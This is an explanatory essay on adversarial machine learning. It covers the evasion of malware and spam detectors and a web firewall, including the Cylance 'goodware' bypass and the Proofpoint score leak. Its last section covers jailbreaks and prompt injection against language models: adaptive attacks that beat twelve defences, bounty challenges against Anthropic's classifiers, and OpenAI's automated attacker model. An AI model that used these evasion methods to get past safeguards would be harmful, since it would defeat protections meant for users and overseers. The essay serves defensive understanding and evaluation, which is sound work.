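The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If a malicious app scores 5 above the threshold in both, the attacker needs at least two changes to get it past the ordinary detector and at least ten to get it past Sec-SVM.

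In the experiments, an attacker who knew the model completely needed two changes to reduce the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. (Demontis and colleagues call this a roughly tenfold improvement, but it is 7.5-fold.) At the same 1% false positive rate, Sec-SVM's detection rate on ordinary malware was only slightly lower than the ordinary detector's. But attackers who encrypt most of their code can hide the features altogether, and with enough changes a malicious app can have almost the same features as a harmless one, so that no choice of weights can separate the two.

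Capping the weights is closely related to adversarial training. For a model that only adds up weights, a formula gives the worst attack exactly, so no search can find a worse one.

*ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) had far fewer inputs to defend. It studied SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to try to make the website's database run them. ModSecurity, a widely used firewall, checks each request against up to 62 expert-written rules. Each matching rule adds between 2 and 5 points, and the firewall blocks requests with too many points. The researchers kept the rules but trained a model to weight them. They then retrained the model on attacks that an automated tool had rewritten to get past it, for example by adding comments that the database ignores. The tool could make up to 2,000 queries per attack and kept the versions that lowered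 the score.

The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate. The ranges cover ModSecurity's four standard settings in the first row and six types of model in the others.

| Firewall | Generated queries: ordinary attacks | Generated queries: rewritten attacks | Real-traffic data: ordinary attacks | Real-traffic data: rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' weights | 61–67% | 34–46% | 76–93% | 31–60% |
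| Learned weights | 83–87% | 58–64% | over 99% | 70–98% |
| Learned weights with adversarial training | 84–87% | 80–85% | over 99% | 93–98% |

Biggio summarised the result as an improvement from 40% to more than 90%, which is about right for the data based on real traffic but overstates the gain on the other dataset. The paper's headline figure of 85% more robustness is a relative gain, from 45.9% to 84.9%. Adversarial training accounts for only part of the improvement. On the real-traffic data, a model with capped weights caught 98.3% of the rewritten attacks without adversarial training and 98.4% with it.

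Unlike the image classifiers, these models lost almost no ordinary accuracy. Floris and colleagues found that the attacker's tool could avoid more than a third of the rules, but that rewriting an attack often triggered other rules by accident. The retrained model relied more on these other rules and on rules the tool couldn't affect. The test was adaptive in that the tool attacked each retrained model afresh. But training and testing used the same tool, so an attacker who rewrote attacks differently might do better. Floris and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains vulnerable to new attacks optimised against it.

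These figures give a concrete idea of workable robustness. If a model stops a share r of attacks, and each attack has the same independent chance of success, the number of failures before the first success averages

**r / (1 − r).**

On the real-traffic data, ModSecurity's best standard setting stopped 59.5% of rewritten attacks, so an attacker would fail about 1.5 times on average before one got through. At 95%, which one of the retrained models reached, the average rises to 19 failures. A system that blocks a visitor after five failures would usually stop the attacker in time at the 95% rate, but act too late at 59.5%. It would have to count failures over a short period, because with a 1% false positive rate, legitimate visitors who send enough requests would also reach five.

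The 75% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to three failed attacks for each success, and the defender would not see those failures, because AutoAttack assumes that the attacker has a copy of the network and can search in private. The firewall's rules are also public, but its operator can keep the retrained weights secret. The operator can then watch attackers practise, as Microsoft could once it ran its malware models on its own servers.

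## What real attackers did and when robust models pay, 2018–2026

Unlike some antivirus makers, Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019 for $1.4 billion, shipped its neural network to customers' computers, where anyone who bought the product could experiment on it unobserved. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber experimented on it this way.

### Two flaws in commercial products

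Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's malware detector. A log file showed each file's score, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. The network used 7,000 features, many of which depended on text in the file. Cylance also kept a short list of trusted programs, including an online game, to prevent false alarms. The researchers guessed that the network had also learned to give higher scores to files containing the game's text. When they added that text to the end of a known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to 999.

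Adding the same text once to each of 384 malicious files got about 84% of them past Cylance's antivirus, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Skylight Cyber raised the figure to 88.5% by adding the text several times. The altered malware still ran, and nothing else in the product stopped the samples it tried. This was Lowd and Meek's good word attack from fourteen years earlier, with one list of words that worked against every customer.

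Ashkenazy contacted Vice before he contacted Cylance, and the attack became public on 18 July. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the attack worked universally. The company added tampering checks to the software that reads files, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It released the patch on 21 July. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a group that handles reports of software flaws, gives Cylance's estimate that the attack worked on 50% of files. The group considered the attack easy even at that rate. It expected the patch to block the published text and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade the model using the remaining features. The US government repeated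 the warning the next day in CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

By Cylance's account, it contained the attack in three days. But on 7 September, 51 days after publication, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition, though it could not check the business edition. Ashkenazy had also warned that a repair might bring back false alarms, because the network favoured games for a reason. BlackBerry Cylance's description of the fix gives no false positive rate from before or after.

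The second case involved Proofpoint, which sells email filters to companies. Its filter wrote spam scores into the headers of emails, the technical data that travels with each message. An outsider could get the scores by writing to addresses that didn't exist, if the customer's mail server returned the messages with their headers. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that an attacker could collect these scores, use them to train a copy of the model, and use the copy to find wording that scored well. Researchers presented the attack at a security conference in 2019, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

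Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw a low 3.7 out of 10. The copied model only helped detect spam, not malware, and Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer system that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it could bounce, and let them remove the scores from the headers. Graham-Cumming and Google's engineers had learned the same lesson about feedback years earlier. Proofpoint's defence is plausible, but it published no test of how many disguised emails got past the whole system.

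Proofpoint's flaw was milder than Cylance's, but Cattell and colleagues report that it was the first in a machine learning model to get a number in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Cylance's got only the CERT warning, which left the severity score blank. Cattell and colleagues explain that the catalogue suits ordinary software, where a specific bug has a specific fix. Repairing a model may mean retraining or redesigning it, and if the model runs on the vendor's servers, outsiders can't reproduce the problem afterwards.

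### How criminals get past models

Researchers found both of these flaws, and none of the accounts describes a criminal using either one. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what criminals do, starting with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

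They then examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's commercial detector. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent the 9,174 it was uncertain about to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the model. The others were merely unfamiliar, such as pages with a company's new logo. Among the 100, attackers had restyled the company's name on 25, blurred its logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and left out the name on 16. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures.

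This doesn't prove that gradient attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. Their sample also excludes every page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. Gradient attacks try to minimize the malicious score, so their most successful pages would be missing from the sample.

The economic argument is stronger. In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus maker Sophos, said that computing an adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trace for defenders to block is expensive. He also asked why he should prioritize this threat when so many simpler attacks already got through. AI systems that write code have since made it cheaper to build such tools.

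Attackers mainly needed skilled labour in a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed. Contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries, but made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982, but probably automated them. The winners' attack may well have taken the most work of the four, even though it used the fewest queries, which is how Lowd and Meek had measured an attack. However, the winners spent some of the six weeks waiting to see how their rivals did.

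Large platforms make it harder still to attack a model directly. By 2022 Facebook had arranged its defences against spam in four layers. The first blocks automated traffic, the second checks whether an account obtained its access legitimately, and the third looks for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth judges the content of a post. A spammer who fails can't tell which layer stopped them, and repeating the same post may get a different response. The first layer also cuts off the rapid queries that many black-box attacks need.

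Academic research mostly studied something other than what real attackers did. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and one in five included experiments on a real system.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already objected to this kind of mismatch in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They accepted that researchers should consider future threats, but argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply. The usual rule for images, that no pixel may change by more than a small amount, rarely passes this test. A phisher, for example, can replace the whole logo, because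 the page only has to convince a hurried reader.

Simple methods can still do great damage. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) describe how criminals in China stole people's photographs and turned them into moving deepfakes. The deepfakes fooled the facial recognition at a government tax office, and the criminals obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each person a cryptographic key, rather than training a more robust face model. Of the eight well-known cases they reviewed, this was the only one in which criminals carried out the attack. Their selection can't show how common such crimes are, because they left out attacks that people devised without algorithms, such as the one that taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

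### Teams with a plan and teams without one

An organisation may do without robust models because it has other ways to stop attackers, or because nobody there has thought about the problem. Surveys suggest that the second reason is much more common.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity and another twelve were in fields such as banking, health care and government, so the group should have been better prepared than most. One analyst was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".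 Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning software already included protection.

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored a model for attacks. One participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Only one remembered a project that had explicitly dealt with such attacks. He worked for a defence contractor and said "we see it all the time".

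*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This comparison is fragile because the sample was so small and both results were close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The p-value was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning. The researchers recruited some of the professionals at a conference in 2023, so the survey is weak evidence about 2026. In a separate study, students at Carnegie Mellon University found hacking exercises, including one on poisoning a chatbot's training data, an engaging way to learn about attacks on models.

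None of these samples represents industry as a whole, but people who test systems for a living describe the same divide. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) drew on an exercise in which a Microsoft team attacked systems that relied on machine learning. Anderson, who had helped create the EMBER malware dataset, concluded that preparedness outside security products was "nearly zero". He found that ordinary access controls and permissions were still these systems' most important protection.

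Facebook and the antivirus makers could reasonably put off robust training because they retrained often, watched for new attacks and could deploy rules quickly. A company that monitors nothing can't justify the delay in the same way. If its attackers never compute a gradient, that is only because simpler changes, such as blurring a logo, are enough to evade its model.

### When the accuracy loss is worth it

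A team that understands the threat still has to decide whether a robust model is worth having. Raff and colleagues compare its expected cost with that of an ordinary model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs c_n, and an error caused by an attacker costs c_a. The two models cost the same when

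**c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).**

The left side represents the ordinary model, which makes some mistakes on legitimate inputs and fails on every attack. The right side represents the robust model, which has a higher error rate on legitimate inputs, but its error rate on attacks is no higher than that.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = A × p. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model is then worth using only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 percentage points. Out of 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model makes 495 mistakes on the 9,900 legitimate ones and fails on all 100 attacks, for a total of 595. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595 mistakes.

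Attackers' successes often cost more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a loan by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, or a court may order it, but a criminal will have moved it abroad. Solving the first equation for z gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting:

**z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)**

The paper's rearranged equation leaves out a z, but its result for equal costs is right. If an attacker's success costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises from 0.95 to about 48 percentage points. The bank should then prefer a robust model that is right only half the time, provided it has no better way to stop the attacks. The table shows the limit for an ordinary model with 95% accuracy.

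| Cost of an attack error, compared with an ordinary error | 0.01% of predictions are attacks | 0.1% are attacks | 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.7 |
| 100 times | 0.94 | 8.6 | 47.7 |
| 1,000 times | 8.6 | 47.5 | 86.4 |

Raff and colleagues advised most companies against building robust models. In the version published in October 2025, they argued more cautiously that most applications may not immediately need one. The formula alone can't support either conclusion, because the answer depends on where most applications fall in the table. Raff and colleagues estimated the attack shares and costs from their own judgement, not measurements.

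The equation also overstates the benefit of robust models, because it treats a robust model with 94.05% accuracy as stopping 94.05% of attacks. The best robust CIFAR-10 network of 2025 stopped about 75%, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 4 points below that of the best unprotected networks. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the unprotected network fails on all of them, the robust network is worth using only when an error on an attack does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary input. The retrained web firewall lost almost no accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it would be worth using at nearly any ratio of harm.

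The assumption that every attack beats an ordinary model also favours robustness. Raff and colleagues cite a test under realistic conditions in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect robust model could prevent only a third as many successful attacks, and the largest acceptable loss at equal costs would fall to about 0.33 points.

Whether a robust model pays also depends on the cost of training it. Raff and colleagues say robust training can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, although Bartoldson and colleagues later estimated only nine times as much per training step. Suppose the extra training costs $1 million, each error costs $1, and the robust model loses 0.5 points of accuracy where the break-even loss is 0.95 points. The model then prevents a net 45 errors per 10,000 predictions and recovers the extra training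 cost after about 222 million predictions. Facebook's system checked that many actions in about 13 minutes in 2011, while a company making 1,000 predictions a day would need about 600 years.

Raff and colleagues recommend making robustness a priority for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They saw few alternatives to a more robust model for Cylance, because anyone could buy its product and study the model inside it. Proofpoint, in their view, needed no special remedy because the attack left the other parts of its detection system intact.

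Elsewhere, they argue, an attacker who has broken in far enough to obtain the model usually has easier options. Somebody who wants to falsify a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of altering the scan. But they expect attacking the model to become the easiest option as companies close off the others. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans even if they don't need it yet.

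### Attacks that nobody has counted

All of these calculations depend on p, the share of predictions that are attacks, which a company can easily underestimate. A successful evasion looks like an ordinary harmless input, and nobody in Mink and colleagues' study was checking for one. The researchers warn that there may be more attacks than the known cases. Those cases include attackers who poisoned VirusTotal's malware detection so that it treated harmless files as malicious, and others who fooled facial recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, to impersonate its customers.

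Raff and colleagues reply that a company can measure p by having experts carefully check a random sample of its model's decisions. If a share p of all predictions are attacks, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean audit gives the following limit with 95% confidence:

**p is below about 3 / n.**

After 300 checks without an attack, the company can be fairly sure that p is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. If all errors do equal harm, 3,000 clean checks are enough to rule out giving up more than about 0.1 points of accuracy for robustness. But if an attack error does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the same checks can't rule out giving up as much as 47.5 points. The company would need about 300,000 clean checks to bring that limit below one point. Audits therefore answer the objection well for spam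 and other frequent errors that do little harm, poorly for rare, very harmful errors, and not at all where a single successful attack would be unacceptable.

The audit also depends on experts recognising disguised attacks, and it covers only the past. The share of attacks can jump from near zero as soon as somebody publishes a method that anyone can copy. Even a perfect audit of Cylance's decisions on 17 July 2019 would not have revealed the risk its customers faced the next day, when such a method was published.

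## Jailbreaks and the robustness of language models, 2022–2026

Attack methods that anyone can copy became a routine problem for AI developers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with building a weapon. Users soon found jailbreaks that got around this training. Some, such as "Do Anything Now", worked on many kinds of request and spread online. Reusing a published jailbreak took no more skill than adding the game's text to malware to get it past Cylance.

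### Harm without a formula

Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Anthropic argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks on image classifiers. One reason they give is that somebody has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful, while a program can check whether an image classifier has given the wrong label.

To decide whether a jailbreak had worked, researchers at first searched the model's answers for set phrases. Most now use another language model as a judge, but many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Attackers can also fool a judge, as they can fool other models. If a developer's filter resembles the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. People who aren't experts also judge answers badly, because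 they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb, for example, would work. A model that refuses everything passes every jailbreak test, so testers must also measure how a defence affects ordinary use.

This uncertainty led to a public argument in June 2026. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but the company said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

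Jailbreak prompts have no natural limit. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually allow only small changes, because a large enough change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the classifier would then be right to label it a dog. Dangerous instructions from a language model are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so an attacker may write anything, at any length, over many messages. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the attacker can also retrain the model. Some prompts clearly shouldn't count as jailbreaks, such as one that asks the model to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied, but researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

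It is also hard to search for attacks in text. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. There is also no formula for "harmful", so the attacker must search for a substitute, such as making the model start its answer by agreeing to help. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a well-known method that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people still routinely do better by trial and error.

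The weakness of automated search also hurts defenders. For images, adversarial training could rely on a strong search, and randomised smoothing could rely on a measure of distance. Rando and colleagues see no comparable foundation for language models. Developers train on known attacks, add filters or alter prompts at random, and nobody can calculate how much security any of these methods provides.

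### What "more robust" can mean

People who disagree about progress are often measuring different things. Let s(a) be the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when a user applies attack a. Then

**average case = the average of s(a) over a chosen set of attacks,**

**worst case = the largest s(a) over all possible attacks,**

**attack cost = the least effort needed to find an attack with s(a) close to 100%.**

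Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks, of which 99 never work and one always does. The average success rate is 1% and the worst-case rate is 100%. If an expert took 40 hours to find the successful attack, breaking the model takes at most 40 hours of expert work. Once somebody publishes the attack, everyone else needs only a few minutes. The developer can then block it, which reduces the average on these 100 attacks to zero. The worst case over all possible prompts may still be 100%, because nobody can test them all.

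### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with old lists of attack prompts or with general search programs not adapted to the defence.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used gradients, some trained a language model to write better attacks, and others had a language model propose variations and kept the best ones. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table shows the share of the attackers' goals that the automated attacks achieved.

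| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

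The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, failed in every trial, but its test measured success differently. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%. On selected tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded every time, despite having only limited information about the systems.

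These results show that the reported figures near zero did not indicate how the defences would perform in the worst case. They are much weaker evidence of how hard each defence was to break, a question Nasr and colleagues deliberately set aside by giving their attackers plenty of computing power. Their search program also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which an operator can hide, as Proofpoint learned. The contestants still got 123 prompt injections past the filters in the strictest setting. Most of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection, so the study provides less evidence about jailbreaks. However, RPO and Circuit Breakers, which target jailbreaks, did as badly as the rest.

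Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They compare training on a fixed list of attacks to the early image defences that learned to resist only a one-step attack.

### Filters built from written rules

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. The researchers reasoned that an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of little use.

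The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many allowed and forbidden questions and answers, translates them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train two guardrails on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

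Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave, and nobody matched the unguarded model's detail on more than six. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the guardrail had flagged the answer. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

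The developers then built a version suitable for everyday use and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The guardrails cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%, a large improvement in the average case, though about 440 prompts still worked. Refusals of harmless questions rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computation.

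A public challenge in February 2025 tested the worst case more directly. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The company pointed out that participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. It also left the guardrails unchanged all week, though it could have updated them during a real attack. The challenge showed that a universal jailbreak existed but took a great deal of work to find.

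### A cheaper guardrail

Earlier guardrails judged the question and the answer separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to read the two together. This increased the guardrails' compute by 50%, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. The first check can have a high false positive rate without inconveniencing users, because it doesn't refuse requests itself.

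In the final version, the first check is a probe. It adds up, with learned weights, numbers that the language model computes anyway while writing its answer. For one medium-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. In a month of tests on real traffic it passed on about 5.5% of it, and for these conversations the system calculates

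**final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.**

The combination works better than either part, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (old version = 100) | Refusals in ordinary use |
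|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| With cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new guardrails add only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, and Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old system refused only 0.073% of harmless requests. Compared with that version, such refusals fell by about a third.

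The evidence of greater robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. At the old version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed partway through the series.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme had also found none in the version with the low-compute first check, but experts outside the programme later succeeded, using automated tools and substantial effort. An unclaimed bounty is therefore only weak evidence that no attack exists, though it is good evidence that finding one takes a lot of effort. The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5, for which HEAL Security reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch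 produced no universal jailbreak.

A successful jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A guardrail that forces attackers to use such methods reduces the harm per success as well as the number of successes. The researchers warn that the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers could find methods that lower the score less.

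Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of the company's newest model, released in September 2026. The one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI put more effort into the model itself. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models. In each round of training, the attacker gets a goal and may alter one part of what the defending model will read, such as a web page or a file. It tests drafts of its attack on the defender and submits the best one. The attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Training then updates both models based on these rewards.

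This is the same contest that Mądry and colleagues set up for images, except that a language model is used to search for attacks instead of the gradient. It also meets Nasr and colleagues' objection to training on a fixed list, because the attacks change as the defender improves. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained it against several defenders with different weaknesses. The training used about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

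GPT-Red found successful attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. On one especially difficult class of attack, the share resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, even without OpenAI's other safeguards. None of the attacks people had written for the contest still worked.

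These are large gains in the average case, but GPT-Red, like the tool that rewrote attacks on the web firewall, supplied attacks for both the training and much of the testing. The human contestants' attacks were more independent, but the contestants had written them for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. In a harder test, on kinds of attack and task that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tried.

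Most of this work concerned prompt injection, and GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that ask for forbidden content. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These figures are again averages over a chosen set of attacks, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

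### How long a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimates how much effort an attack takes by timing its own experts. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, they needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. On the later one, they had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. They succeeded in both cases, as they had with every system the institute had tested.

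At an assumed rate of $200 an hour for an expert's time, the cost of a jailbreak rises from about $33 to at least $1,400. That could discourage somebody looking for a quick profit, but not a well-funded group with a serious purpose.

Seven hours was close to the best case for defenders in 2025. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, described a jailbreak for biological misuse that took five hours and one for other harmful content that took 10 minutes. Models with public parameters were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its training to refuse, and the developer can't repair the copy afterwards.

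More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute concluded that robustness depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into building and testing defences.

The figures from 2026 do not show another 40-fold rise. In the spring, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew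 about, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

A jailbreak for cyberattacks that took six hours of expert work and one for biology that took seven don't form a trend, because developers protect the two subjects differently. Expert hours may also become a worse measure of the effort an attack takes as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

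The institute still sees value in making jailbreaks harder. Other developers eventually build equally capable models more cheaply, and some of those models will have weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay widespread access to dangerous abilities, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

### The dispute over progress

On this evidence, newer models resist more attacks on average, and the best-defended ones take much longer to break in some subjects. Nobody has shown that any of them is secure in the worst case. Rando and colleagues don't dispute the average gains, so their claim that the field is making no progress is about the worst case and researchers' ability to measure it.

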